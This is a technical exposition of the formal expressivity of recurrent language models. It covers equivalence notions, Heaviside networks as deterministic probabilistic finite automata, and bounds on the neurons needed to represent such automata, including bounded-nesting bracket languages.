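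No other method needs fewer flips on average. *Efficient Rejection Sampling in the Entropy-Optimal Range* (Draper and Saad, 2025) restates Knuth and Yao's result that this average lies between $H$ and $H+2$, where $H$ is the entropy of the target distribution in bits. In the example, $H$ is about 0.92 and the average is 2 flips, since each flip ends the procedure with probability ½.

A Turing machine has finitely many states, so it could not store an arbitrary infinite tree of flips. But the binary digits of a rational number eventually repeat, and *MichelangeRoll* (2025) uses this to fit the tree for any rational distribution into finite memory. Zhou and colleagues prove that $n$ nodes are enough for any probability with a denominator of at most $2^n$. A choice between two moves therefore adds only about as many states to the PTM as the denominator has binary digits. If there are more than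 two moves, the machine can either take the first or go by an empty step to a new state, where it chooses among the rest in the same way with rescaled probabilities.

This simulation preserves the probability of every string but increases the number of paths. The rational PTM has one path that yields $a$, while the PTM has infinitely many, one for each number of times it starts over. Nowak and colleagues therefore claim only weak equivalence, and they suspect that strong equivalence fails.

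Their suspicion is correct. The weight of a PTM's path is always a power of two, and ⅓ is not, so no PTM path can match a path with weight ⅓, whatever method of simulation we use. Under the literal definition of PTMs, even a rational PTM that writes $a$ with certainty and halts has no strongly equivalent PTM, because every step of a PTM halves the weight of its path. We could avoid this by counting two identical moves as one, but the weights would still be powers of two, so no path could have weight ⅓.

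Rational PTMs and 2PDAs, by contrast, are strongly equivalent, as Nowak and colleagues prove. When the Turing machine moves its head left, the automaton makes two moves, one with the original probability and output and one empty step with probability one. The empty step starts from a state used only for that head movement, so we can translate the automaton's path back unambiguously. In the other direction, when the automaton pushes a symbol without popping one, the Turing machine has to shift part of its tape by one cell. The number of steps grows with the contents of the tape, but each step has probability one.

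Strong equivalence therefore allows any number of extra steps that involve no random choice, so it does not preserve running time. Nowak and colleagues infer that real-time deterministic PTMs and real-time deterministic 2PDAs are also strongly equivalent, as special cases of the theorem. Their construction does not prove this, because it uses an empty step for a leftward movement, and the resulting automaton is no longer real-time.

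### Weak and strong in linguistics

The terms come from linguistics. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky distinguished the set of strings a grammar generates, its weak generative capacity, from the set of structural descriptions it generates, its strong generative capacity. A structural description is typically a tree that shows how words combine into phrases.

Butoi, Cotterell and Chiang (2023), in *Convergence and Diversity in the Control Hierarchy*, object that strong equivalence in this sense is not precise unless structural descriptions are defined first. They instead propose two definitions based on derivation trees. Two systems are d-weakly equivalent if their derivation trees can be matched one-to-one so that matched trees yield the same string. They are d-strongly equivalent if matched trees also have the same shape, ignoring labels and branch order.

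The grammar with the single rule $S \to a$ and the grammar with the rules $S \to S$ and $S \to a$ both generate only the string $a$. The first grammar has one derivation, but the second has infinitely many because it can apply $S \to S$ any number of times, so the two are not d-weakly equivalent.

Butoi and colleagues give an example of two models that are d-weakly but not d-strongly equivalent. One is the grammar $S \to AA$, $A \to a$. The other is a pushdown automaton that replaces $S$ on its stack with $AA$ and then emits an $a$ for each $A$ it pops. Each has a single derivation of $aa$, so they are d-weakly equivalent. They are not d-strongly equivalent because the grammar's derivation is a branching tree and the automaton's is a chain of configurations.

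Nowak and colleagues use "strong equivalence" to mean d-weak equivalence with probabilities added. This definition places no condition on the shape of a derivation, so a proof that a network is strongly equivalent to some automaton doesn't show that the network combines words into phrases the way a linguist's grammar does.

The two literatures also define weak equivalence differently. Butoi and colleagues require two models to define the same set of strings, while Nowak and colleagues make the stronger requirement that the models assign those strings the same probabilities.

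### Total variation distance

A softmax network with finite scores can never be weakly equivalent to a model that gives some string probability zero, but it may come close. Svete and colleagues measure closeness by the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_{y \in \Sigma^*} |p(y) - q(y)|.$$

For tight models, the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of strings. It is 0 when the models are weakly equivalent and 1 when no string has positive probability under both. The two counting networks compared in the first section are about 0.19 apart, and they differ most on the set that contains only the string $a$.

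Two models with similar next-symbol distributions can give very different probabilities to a long string, because the errors multiply. If every next-symbol probability along a string of 1,000 symbols is 0.1% too low, the probability of the string is 63% too low. Svete and colleagues point out that such large relative errors barely change the total variation distance between tight models, because strings beyond a certain length have almost no probability in total.

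For the same reason, the distance cannot separate classes of language models. As the previous section explained, finite automata can approximate any tight language model by keeping finitely many strings that hold nearly all of its probability. If we discard strings with total probability $\delta$ and rescale the others to add up to one, the distance is exactly $\delta$ before any rounding, because the remaining strings gain the probability that the discarded ones lose. The automaton can be deterministic, with a separate state for each prefix. Every class that contains the deterministic PFSAs can therefore approximate every tight language model arbitrarily well, so a theorem that some family of networks can approximate all PFSAs, or all PCFGs, does not show that the family is more expressive than finite automata.

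However, the automaton may need a very large number of states. The Catalan grammar with both rules at probability ½ produces a string longer than $n$ with probability $\binom{2n}{n}/4^n \approx 1/\sqrt{\pi n}$. An automaton that cuts off the long strings therefore needs about 3,200 states for a distance of 0.01 and about 318,000 for a distance of 0.001.

An approximation theorem can still be informative if it limits the size of the network. Svete and colleagues prove that softmax Elman networks can approximate any PFSA, and that the number of hidden values they need is the PFSA's number of states times its number of symbols, however small the permitted error.

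Other measures of closeness can separate classes. When $p$ is the distribution of the data, the usual training loss equals the relative entropy $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ plus a constant that does not depend on the model $q$. Let $p$ be the Catalan grammar with both rules at probability ½, and let $q$ be any PFSA. From every state that can lead to a stop, the PFSA stops within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability. So $q(a^n) \le C r^n$ for some constants $C$ and $r < 1$, and $\log\frac{1}{q(a^n)}$ grows at least in proportion to $n$.

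The average length of the grammar's strings is infinite because the probabilities $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$ add up to infinity, so the average of $\log\frac{1}{q(a^n)}$ under $p$ is also infinite for every PFSA $q$. The relative entropy is this average minus the entropy of $p$, which is finite, so it is infinite as well. This holds even for a PFSA within 0.001 of the grammar in total variation distance.

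## What can a network with finitely many hidden states represent?

When a recurrent network has finitely many hidden states, we can describe exactly which language models it can represent. The standard example is the Heaviside network, an Elman network whose hidden values are only 0 or 1. Svete and Cotterell proved that Heaviside networks represent exactly the language models that deterministic PFSAs define. Their theorem extends a much older result about the sets of strings that networks can recognise.

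### Nerve nets and finite automata

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the brain as a network of neurons that either fire or stay silent at each time step. Yu (1997), in *Regular Languages*, traces the formal study of finite automata back to this work. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, showed that the sets of input histories such a network can recognise by firing a particular neuron are exactly the regular sets, which are the sets finite automata can recognise. He published this result more widely in 1956. Kleene also described a set that a simple program can recognise but no finite automaton can.

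In his 1954 doctoral thesis, Marvin Minsky showed how to turn any finite automaton into a network of on/off neurons. Svete and Cotterell added probabilities to this construction and proved the converse for language models, that every Heaviside network corresponds to a deterministic PFSA.

### From a network to an automaton

The converse is the easier half. A Heaviside network with $D$ neurons has at most $2^D$ hidden states. We build an automaton with one state for each of them:

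- The automaton starts in state $h_0$ with probability one.
- In state $h$ it emits the symbol $y$ with probability $\rho(Eh + d)_y$ and moves to the state $\alpha(Uh + Vr(y) + b)$.
- In state $h$ it stops with probability $\rho(Eh + d)_{\text{EOS}}$.

The output projection $\rho$ returns numbers that add up to one, so this is a valid PFSA. It is deterministic because the hidden state and the symbol together fix the next hidden state. On a string $y_1 \cdots y_T$ the automaton passes through the same vectors $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T$ as the network, and the probability of its only path is

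$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho(Eh_{t-1} + d)_{y_t} \cdot \rho(Eh_T + d)_{\text{EOS}},$$

which is the probability that the network gives the string.

Cotterell and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons over the alphabet $\{a, b\}$. The first neuron switches on at the first $a$, the second switches on at the first $b$, and both then stay on. The score of $a$ is the first neuron's value, and the score of $b$ is the second's. EOS has the same score as $a$ until a $b$ occurs, and a score of $-\infty$ from then on. Applying softmax to these scores gives the following automaton.

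| Hidden state | Symbols so far | Chance of $a$ | Chance of $b$ | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| (1, 0) | Only $a$ | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| (0, 1) | Only $b$ | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Once this network generates a $b$, it can never stop. The only finite strings it can generate are $\varepsilon, a, aa, \dots$, and their total probability is about 0.577, so the model is not tight. The proof still applies because it copies each next-symbol distribution separately and does not depend on the total probability of finite strings. Cotterell and colleagues cite the example as a case where the number of useful states is exponential in the number of neurons. But a state is usually called useful only if it can lead to a stop, and only two of the four states here can.

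### From an automaton to a network

For the other half of the theorem, we have to choose weights that make a network imitate a given deterministic PFSA. Take this automaton with two states, which starts in state 0:

| State | On $a$ | On $b$ | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, to state 1 | 0.3, to state 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1, to state 1 | 0.6, to state 0 | 0.3 |

**The hidden state.** The network has one neuron for each pair of a state and a symbol. The neuron $(q, y)$ is on when the automaton is in state $q$ and the symbol $y$ took it there, so exactly one neuron is on at a time. Two states and two symbols give four neurons, which we order as $(0,a), (0,b), (1,a), (1,b)$. No symbol took the automaton to its initial state 0, but only the state affects what happens next, so we can pair it with any symbol. We choose $a$, which gives $h_0 = (1,0,0,0)$.

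The simpler construction with one neuron per state doesn't work for every automaton, because an Elman network adds the contributions of the old state and the symbol. Suppose $a$ switches between two states and $b$ leaves the state unchanged. The neuron for state 1 must then be on after state 0 with $a$ and after state 1 with $b$, and off after state 0 with $b$ and after state 1 with $a$. Both pairs of cases contain each state once and each symbol once, so the neuron's input summed over each pair is the same. This is a contradiction, because the sum must be positive for the first pair and cannot be positive for the second.

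The column of the recurrence matrix $U$ for the pair $(q, y)$ has a 1 in row $(q', y')$ if the automaton can move from $q$ to $q'$ on $y'$. The product $Uh_{t-1}$ therefore marks every move available from the current state. In the example, both states go to state 1 on $a$ and to state 0 on $b$, so all four columns are the same.

**The input matrix.** A one-hot vector $r(y_t)$, with a 1 in the position of the symbol and zeros elsewhere, represents each symbol. The column of $V$ for the symbol $y'$ has a 1 in row $(q', y')$ if some state moves to $q'$ on $y'$. The product $Vr(y_t)$ therefore marks every pair that the new symbol could lead to. (We could also put a 1 in every row that contains $y'$, since $U$ already rules out moves that don't exist.)

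$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&0\\ 0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry of the bias vector $b$ is $-1$. Each neuron receives one bit from $U$ and one from $V$, and their sum minus 1 is positive only if both bits are 1, so the Heaviside function computes a logical AND. A neuron switches on if the current state has a move to $q'$ on $y'$ and $y'$ is the symbol that has just arrived. In a deterministic automaton, this is true of at most one neuron. The AND also requires that at most one neuron was on at the previous step, which determinism guarantees. If two had been on, an entry of $Uh_{t-1}$ could reach 2 and switch on a neuron for the wrong symbol.

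If the automaton has no move for the symbol, all neurons switch off and the later next-symbol distributions are meaningless. The string's probability is still zero because it already contains a factor of zero.

**The output matrix.** The column of $E$ for $(q, y)$ holds the next-symbol distribution of state $q$, with rows for $a$, $b$ and EOS, and the constants $d$ are all zero:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&0.5&0.1&0.1\\ 0.3&0.3&0.6&0.6\\ 0.2&0.2&0.3&0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

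Since only one neuron is on, $Eh_t$ is one column of this matrix, and sparsemax leaves it unchanged. For softmax we use the logarithms of the entries, as in the first section. If an entry is zero, its logarithm is $-\infty$, and we have to count $-\infty \cdot 0$ as 0. Standard floating-point arithmetic treats this product as invalid, so a program has to look up the column instead of multiplying.

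We can now run the network on the string $ab$. The first column of $E$ gives $a$ probability 0.5 at the start. When $a$ arrives, the new hidden state is

$$h_1 = H\big((0,1,1,0) + (0,0,1,0) - (1,1,1,1)\big) = H(-1,0,1,-1) = (0,0,1,0),$$

where $H$ is the Heaviside function. The neuron $(1,a)$ is on, and its column gives $b$ probability 0.6. When $b$ arrives,

$$h_2 = H\big((0,1,1,0) + (0,1,0,0) - (1,1,1,1)\big) = H(-1,1,0,-1) = (0,1,0,0).$$

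The neuron $(0,b)$ is on, and its column gives EOS probability 0.2. The network therefore gives $ab$ the probability $0.5 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.2 = 0.06$, and so does the automaton.

Converting this network back into an automaton gives $2^4 = 16$ states, but the network only reaches three of them, $(0,a)$, $(1,a)$ and $(0,b)$. States $(0,a)$ and $(0,b)$ have the same next-symbol distribution and the same transitions, so merging them recovers the original two-state automaton. The construction uses more neurons than this example needs, since neuron $(1,b)$ never switches on. The next section covers how many neurons a network must have.

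Researchers also use the conversion from networks to automata to study trained networks. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a network's initial hidden vector and follows every possible input, treating each distinct hidden vector as a state. If two input sequences lead to the same vector, the network responds identically to anything that follows. The automaton is complete when every transition leads to a vector already found. This is the proof above applied only to the hidden states that the network reaches.

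### Other activation functions

The only inputs to the Heaviside function in this construction are $-1$, 0 and 1, as Svete and Cotterell observe. ReLU maps these to 0, 0 and 1, as the Heaviside function does, so we can swap it in without changing any weights or adding neurons. ReLU networks can therefore represent every deterministic PFSA. They can also represent other language models, such as the counting network in the first section, because their hidden values are not limited to a finite set.

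Svete and Cotterell note that the argument is harder for the sigmoid. In the run above, the neuron $(0,b)$ receives an input of exactly 0 at the first step, and the sigmoid of 0 is ½ however much we scale the weights. A bias of $-\tfrac32$ avoids the problem, because every input is then at least ½ from 0. With large enough weights, the hidden values of a sigmoid network then stay as close to 0 or 1 as we like on strings of any length, though they never equal 0 or 1.

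### What follows from the equivalence

The equivalence is strong as well as weak, because both constructions match the automaton's path for a string to the network's sequence of hidden states, with the same probability at each step. Svete and Cotterell state the theorem for weak equivalence and mention strong equivalence in a note to their proofs.

The conversion from networks to automata works for any output projection, but the conversion from automata to networks does not. Softmax with finite scores cannot produce a probability of zero, so Heaviside networks that use it represent exactly the language models of deterministic PFSAs in which every state gives a positive probability to every symbol and to stopping.

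The theorem also implies that Heaviside networks cannot represent some language models. If a Heaviside network reads a prefix and then the same symbol repeatedly, some hidden state must recur within $2^D$ steps, and from then on the next-symbol distributions cycle. But in the non-deterministic automaton for $ab^nc$ described earlier, the probability of $c$ falls with every additional $b$, so no Heaviside network can represent its distribution, however many neurons it has.

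The same limit rules out some hidden Markov models, which move at random between unobserved states and emit symbols along the way. These models define the same distributions as PFSAs, including some that no deterministic PFSA can define. Svete and Cotterell's proof covers only deterministic PFSAs, as they make clear in their discussion. At one point, though, they describe their result as a complete equivalence between Heaviside networks and finite-state language models, a class they define using PFSAs of any kind.

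Because a Heaviside network can be converted to an automaton, we can use known algorithms for automata to answer questions about it. For example, we can test whether two tight networks with rational weights and sparsemax outputs represent the same language model by converting both to deterministic PFSAs, then minimizing and comparing them. This can be slow, because the automata may have exponentially many states.

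### Any finite set of hidden values

The conversion from networks to automata requires only that the hidden state have finitely many possible values, so it works for any recurrent network with this property, not just those that use the Heaviside function. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), a recurrent network used as a recogniser, with $D$ hidden values of $k$ bits each, is a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. For a language model, we also attach the network's next-symbol distributions to the states. The same conversion covers designs such as LSTMs, which carry a second vector called the memory cell from step to step, if we count the bits of both vectors.

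A deployed network stores its hidden values in a fixed number of bits, so every deployed recurrent language model is finite-state. This argument requires that the same hidden state and symbol always lead to the same next hidden state. Nowak and colleagues point out that hardware and compilers may reorder the additions within an update, which can change a floating-point result. If the order varies from run to run, the network no longer corresponds to a deterministic automaton.

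A network with 1,000 hidden values of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32{,}000}$ hidden states, or about $10^{9{,}633}$.

Being finite-state therefore tells us little about what a deployed network can do. Any program on a computer with a fixed amount of memory is finite-state for the same reason. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than $2^{100\text{ billion}}$ possible configurations, so it can count and match brackets up to very large sizes. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott considered finite automata a better approximation to a physical machine than Turing machines are. They also doubted that the extra power of Turing machines matters much, since few of the functions that require it come up in practice.

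The limits of a finite automaton only apply to strings long enough to exhaust its states. The ReLU counting network from the first section, whose chance of stopping approaches one as the string grows, represents a distribution that no finite-state machine can match. Storing its count as a 32-bit integer makes it a finite-state machine, but it still counts correctly up to $2^{31} - 1$, more than two billion symbols. If the softmax is exact, the total variation distance between the 32-bit version and the ideal one is less than $e^{-10^{18}}$, which is too small for any experiment to detect.

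Finite-state models also differ greatly in how compactly they can represent a language. Bergsträßer and colleagues study fixed-precision transformers in which each position attends to a single other position. These transformers are also finite-state, but they recognise only some of the regular languages, whereas fixed-precision recurrent networks can recognise all of them. However, for every $n$ there is a transformer of size polynomial in $n$ whose shortest accepted string has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. If a finite automaton accepts any string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, so an automaton for the same language needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states. A recurrent network with $2^{kD}$ states therefore needs $kD > 2^n$ to recognise this language, which makes it exponentially larger than the transformer.

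The states of a recurrent network are not independent, because the network computes all of their next-symbol distributions from the same weights. A Heaviside network with 100 neurons and an alphabet of 1,000 symbols has up to $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ states but only about 211,000 weights. In an arbitrary automaton of that size, each state's distribution could be chosen independently, so the network can represent only a tiny fraction of the automata with that many states. Svete and Cotterell see the shared weights as an advantage for learning, because they can be fitted to data without estimating each transition separately, as a table of $n$-gram probabilities requires.

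Some finite-state networks cannot do what very small automata can. The floating-point state-space models from the first section have a huge number of hidden states, but they cannot tell whether a count is even, which an automaton can do with two states.

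## How large must a network be to represent a given automaton?

Minsky's construction turns a deterministic automaton with $|Q|$ states over an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols into a network of $|Q||\Sigma|$ neurons. Since $D$ binary neurons have $2^D$ joint settings, 20 neurons could in principle distinguish a million states. Some automata can be represented this compactly, but most can't. The required size also depends on whether the network only has to follow the automaton's transitions or has to reproduce its probabilities too.

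### Following the moves

A counting argument shows that 20 neurons are usually too few for an automaton with a million states. A Heaviside neuron with $k$ binary inputs can compute at most $2^{k^2}$ different functions. Over a two-letter alphabet, each of $D$ neurons has $D+1$ inputs, the $D$ old hidden values and one bit for the symbol, so there are at most $2^{D(D+1)^2}$ update rules. At least $|Q|^{|Q|}$ automata with $|Q|$ states differ in more than the names of their states. If $|Q|$ is a million, this is more than the number of update rules for 250 neurons, so some of these automata need more than 250.

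The lecture notes by Cotterell and colleagues describe two constructions for automata without probabilities that need far fewer than $|Q||\Sigma|$ neurons. The first, A. K. Dewdney's from 1977, numbers the states and writes each number with two digits in base $s = \lceil\sqrt{|Q|}\,\rceil$. With one neuron for each value of each digit, 10,000 states take 200 neurons, of which two are on at a time. As in Minsky's construction, the network keeps a separate copy of these neurons for each symbol.

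The hard part is computing the digits of the next state. For each symbol and each value of a digit, the network must recognise the states from which the symbol leads to a state with that digit value. These states form a pattern of marked cells in an $s \times s$ grid, where the first digit gives the row and the second the column. A neuron adds one weight for the row and one for the column, so it cannot recognise every pattern, but it can recognise any set of cells within a single row or column. Two neurons can recognise the diagonal if one checks that the row number is at least the column number and the other checks that it is at most the column number. After the rows and columns are renumbered, two neurons can recognise any pattern with at most one marked cell in each row and column.

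Dewdney showed that about $2\sqrt n$ of these simple pieces cover any pattern with $n$ marked cells. The $2|\Sigma|s$ patterns have about $s$ marked cells each on average, so each pattern takes on the order of $|Q|^{1/4}$ pieces, and the whole network has $O(|\Sigma||Q|^{3/4})$ neurons. Alon, Dewdney and Ott published a construction with the same exponent in 1991.

Piotr Indyk reduced the size to $O(|\Sigma|\sqrt{|Q|})$ in 1995. He wrote each state's number with four digits, which left only about $4|\Sigma||Q|^{1/4}$ patterns to recognise. He also used larger pieces, which can have a marked cell in every column provided that the marked row never moves back as we go from left to right. The number of pieces a pattern needs depends on how we number the states, and Indyk used a probabilistic argument to show that a good enough numbering always exists.

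| Construction | Neurons, up to a constant | Two letters, a million states | Updates per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky (1954) | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert\lvert Q\rvert$ | 2,000,000 | One |
| Dewdney (1977) | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert\lvert Q\rvert^{3/4}$ | 63,000 | Several |
| Indyk (1995) | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert\sqrt{\lvert Q\rvert}$ | 2,000 | Several |

Dewdney's and Indyk's networks need several updates per symbol because they recognise the pieces, combine them and select the right symbol in separate steps. A language model built this way would have to take empty steps between symbols.

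Indyk also proved that some automata over a two-letter alphabet need on the order of $\sqrt{|Q|}$ neurons, so his construction is optimal for that alphabet up to a constant factor. Svete and Cotterell cite his lower bound as $|\Sigma|\sqrt{|Q|}$ for alphabets of any size, but a construction in their own appendix uses $O(\log|\Sigma|\sqrt{|\Sigma||Q|})$ neurons, which is fewer when the alphabet is large. It splits each state into copies, one for each symbol that can lead into it. At most one symbol then leads from any state to any other, so the network can encode symbols in about $\log|\Sigma|$ bits.

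### Matching the probabilities

These savings do not carry over to language models, because the output scores are a linear function of the hidden state. In Dewdney's encoding, the score of a symbol would be a weight for the first digit plus a weight for the second. Each symbol would then have only about $2\sqrt{|Q|}$ weights, while an automaton can assign it a different probability in each of its $|Q|$ states.

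Svete and Cotterell conclude that some deterministic PFSAs require $\Omega(|Q|)$ neurons, meaning at least a constant times $|Q|$. They also claim a lower bound of $\Omega(|\Sigma|)$. As printed, their theorems imply that the number of neurons exceeds every function that grows faster than linearly, which is impossible, but the intended claims are clear from the proofs.

The proof of the bound in $|Q|$ has a gap. It starts from an automaton whose $|Q|$ next-symbol distributions are linearly independent and concludes that the output matrix needs a column for each. But a next-symbol distribution is a list of $|\Sigma|+1$ numbers, so at most $|\Sigma|+1$ of them can be linearly independent. According to a note to the proof, the alphabet must be at least as large as the set of states. For a fixed alphabet, the proof therefore gives no bound that grows with $|Q|$. In their later paper on lower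 bounds, Svete and colleagues give a bound equal to the smaller of $|Q|$ and $|\Sigma|+1$.

This weaker bound is an instance of the softmax bottleneck, which Zhilin Yang and colleagues described in 2018. If a network has $D$ hidden values, its score vectors all lie in a $D$-dimensional slice of the space of possible scores. The network cannot represent an automaton whose distributions need more dimensions, even if the hidden values are arbitrary real numbers. However, the bottleneck never requires $D$ to be much larger than the size of the alphabet.

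The linear bound in $|Q|$ is nevertheless true for Heaviside networks. The following proof, which is not in either paper, uses the fact that their hidden values are 0 or 1. Take an automaton over the single letter $a$ whose $N$ states form a cycle. In state $i$ it emits $a$ and moves on with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+1)$, where $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th prime number, and otherwise it stops. The odds of $a$ against stopping are then 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. In a softmax network, the logarithm of these odds is the score of $a$ minus the score of EOS, so

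$$\log \pi_i = c + \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d h_d, \qquad h_d \in \{0,1\},$$

where the numbers $c$ and $w_1, \dots, w_D$ are the same for every state. This makes $N$ logarithms into whole-number combinations of only $D+1$ numbers. If $N > D+1$, there must be integers $k_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i k_i \log \pi_i = 0$, and therefore $\prod_i \pi_i^{k_i} = 1$. This contradicts the unique factorisation of whole numbers into primes, so $D \ge N-1$. If the output has no constants $d$, as in Svete and Cotterell's definition, then $D \ge N$. Minsky's construction uses $N$ neurons here, so it is optimal to within one.

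The primes are one example, but the bound holds for nearly every choice of probabilities. There are only finitely many ways to assign hidden vectors to the $|Q|$ states, and each confines the $|Q|$ log-odds to a subspace of dimension at most $D+1$. If $D+1 < |Q|$, the union of these subspaces has zero volume. So with probability one, an automaton with randomly chosen positive probabilities needs at least $|Q|-1$ neurons, whatever its moves are.

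Svete and Cotterell suggest that a network might be smaller if the table of next-symbol probabilities, with a row for each state, has low rank. The prime example shows that low rank isn't enough to make Heaviside networks smaller, because its table has only two columns and so has rank at most two.

More precision doesn't lower the bound either. The proof works for any rational hidden values, so it also applies to ReLU networks with rational weights. A network can avoid the bound if its hidden values are irrational, or if a non-linear function turns the hidden state into scores.

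### The size of the alphabet

Svete and Cotterell sketch a proof of the bound in $|\Sigma|$ using a family of three-state automata. The symbol $y_1$ leads from state 0 to state 1, and every other symbol leads from state 0 to state 2. They argue that a compact code for the symbols must fail, because the neurons for state 2 would have to respond to the code of every symbol except $y_1$, and would then respond to the code of $y_1$ too.

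But the input matrix doesn't have to give every symbol its own code. If all symbols except $y_1$ share one column, three neurons are enough for an alphabet of any size. In general, two symbols that cause the same transition from every state can share a column, and the output matrix can still give them different probabilities. A fixed number of states allows only finitely many different sets of transitions, so the number of neurons needed stops growing as the alphabet grows. A lower bound linear in $|\Sigma|$ can hold only if the number of states grows too. The softmax bottleneck gives such a bound, since $|\Sigma|+1$ states with sufficiently different distributions require $|\Sigma|$ neurons.

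The abstract of Svete and Cotterell's paper makes a stronger claim, that an arbitrary deterministic PFSA requires $\Omega(|Q||\Sigma|)$ neurons. This doesn't follow from separate linear lower bounds in $|Q|$ and $|\Sigma|$, because $|Q|+|\Sigma|$ satisfies both. The claim is also false for large alphabets. The following construction, which is not in the paper, uses about $3|Q|\sqrt{|\Sigma|}$ neurons and one update per symbol.

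Suppose that for each state $q$, some weighted sum of the neurons equals 1 when the automaton is in $q$ and 0 otherwise. We can then choose $U$ so that each state adds any number we like to a neuron's input, and choose $V$ so that each symbol does the same. For a target state $q'$, let $n$ be the number of state-symbol pairs that lead to it.

- If more than $\sqrt n$ symbols lead from a state to $q'$, we give that state one neuron, which turns on when the automaton is in the state and reads one of those symbols. There are fewer than $\sqrt n$ such states.
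- For every other state, we list the symbols that lead to $q'$. No list is longer than $\sqrt n$. For each position on the lists we use two neurons. If the symbol in that position on the current state's list has number $g$, one neuron turns on when the number of the incoming symbol is at least $g$, and the other when it is greater than $g$. The difference between the two neurons is 1 only if the incoming symbol is the one on the list.

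The single neurons and the differences sum to 1 when the next state is $q'$ and 0 otherwise, so the assumption holds again after the update. Each target takes at most $3\sqrt n$ neurons. Since the values of $n$ add up to at most $|Q||\Sigma|$, the total is at most $3|Q|\sqrt{|\Sigma|}$, plus one neuron to mark the start. The output matrix then gives each state its own distribution, through sparsemax or, if all probabilities are positive, softmax. With 10,000 symbols, this takes about 300 neurons per state, compared with 10,000 in Minsky's construction.

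The worst case for a Heaviside language model therefore lies between $|Q|-1$ neurons and roughly $3|Q|\sqrt{|\Sigma|}$.

### Brackets with bounded nesting

These are worst cases, and some automata with a regular structure need far fewer neurons. The best-known example, from *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), concerns strings of correctly nested brackets with $k$ types of bracket and at most $m$ open at once. Human sentences also nest clauses inside one another, but rarely more than three deep.

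To continue such a string, a machine has to store which brackets are open and in what order. An automaton needs a separate state for each possible list of open brackets, and there are more than $k^m$ such lists. The network of Hewitt and colleagues instead stores the list itself as a stack with $m$ slots. An opening bracket moves the stack's contents down one slot and is written in the top slot, while a closing bracket moves the contents up one slot.

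An Elman network has only one recurrence matrix, so it cannot switch between the two shifts. The construction therefore keeps two copies of the stack, one for opening brackets and one for closing brackets, and one copy is always empty. At each step the network computes both shifts, and the input matrix adds a large negative number to the copy that doesn't match the symbol, which sets that copy to zero. If each slot has one neuron per bracket type, the network needs $2mk$ neurons.

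To reduce this further, the construction stores each bracket's type in binary, using $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ bits. The output must give a high score only to the closing bracket that matches the top slot. If the score counted only matching 1s, a top slot holding 11 would match every 1 in both 01 and 11. The construction therefore also stores the opposite of each bit, so that only the right code matches in all $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ places. Including some extra neurons that help set the scores, the Elman network needs $6m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - 2m$ neurons. An LSTM needs half as many, because its gates can choose between adding and removing a bracket without a second copy.

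With 100,000 types of bracket and a depth of three, the automaton has about $10^{15}$ states, but the Elman network has 300 neurons and the LSTM 150.

No recurrent model can do much better. After $m$ opening brackets there are $k^m$ possible lists of unclosed brackets, and the memory must distinguish them all because each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. A memory of $d$ values with $p$ bits each has $2^{dp}$ settings, so $d \ge m\log_2 k/p$, whatever the update rule.

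Hewitt and colleagues count a network as generating a set of strings if, for some threshold $\epsilon$, the set contains exactly the strings in which the network gives every symbol, including the stop symbol, a next-symbol probability of at least $\epsilon$. The network doesn't have to match any particular distribution over those strings, so the result is weaker than an exact match of probabilities.

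In 2020 they also trained LSTMs of the size given by their formula on strings with up to 128 bracket types and nesting depths of three and five. After training on 20 million tokens, the networks' error in predicting closing brackets was below $10^{-4}$, even on strings up to twice as long as any in training. For the larger settings, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks could not have learned each automaton state separately.

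### Other automata with a bounded stack

Hewitt and colleagues see their result as a partial explanation of why recurrent networks are good at syntax. Svete and colleagues, in their paper on efficient representation, show that the same construction works for languages with no nesting at all. They consider automata whose only memory is a stack of at most $m$ symbols, where a move can depend on the whole stack and change all of it. In general these automata are no easier to compress than other PFSAs, since any PFSA can store its state as a single stack symbol. But a deterministic one compresses well if it meets three conditions:

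- The input symbols fall into $K$ groups, and all the symbols in a group rearrange the stack in the same way. The rearrangement must be a linear function of the stack's bits, plus a constant. Shifting every slot by one place is an example.
- After the rearrangement, each slot either stays as it is, becomes empty or receives a stack symbol that depends only on the input symbol. The input symbol alone determines which of these happens to each slot.
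- The scores for the next symbol are a linear function of the stack's bits, plus a constant.

If there are $|\Gamma|$ stack symbols, a slot takes $\lceil\log_2(|\Gamma|+1)\rceil$ bits, with one code reserved for an empty slot. The network keeps $K$ copies of the stack, so it has $Km\lceil\log_2(|\Gamma|+1)\rceil$ neurons. The recurrence matrix applies all $K$ rearrangements, and the input matrix turns off the copies that belong to the wrong groups by subtracting 1 from each of their bits. In the remaining copy, the input matrix leaves the bits it should keep unchanged and subtracts 1 from each bit of a slot it should empty. To write a symbol, it adds 1 where the new code has a 1 and subtracts 1 where the new code has a 0.

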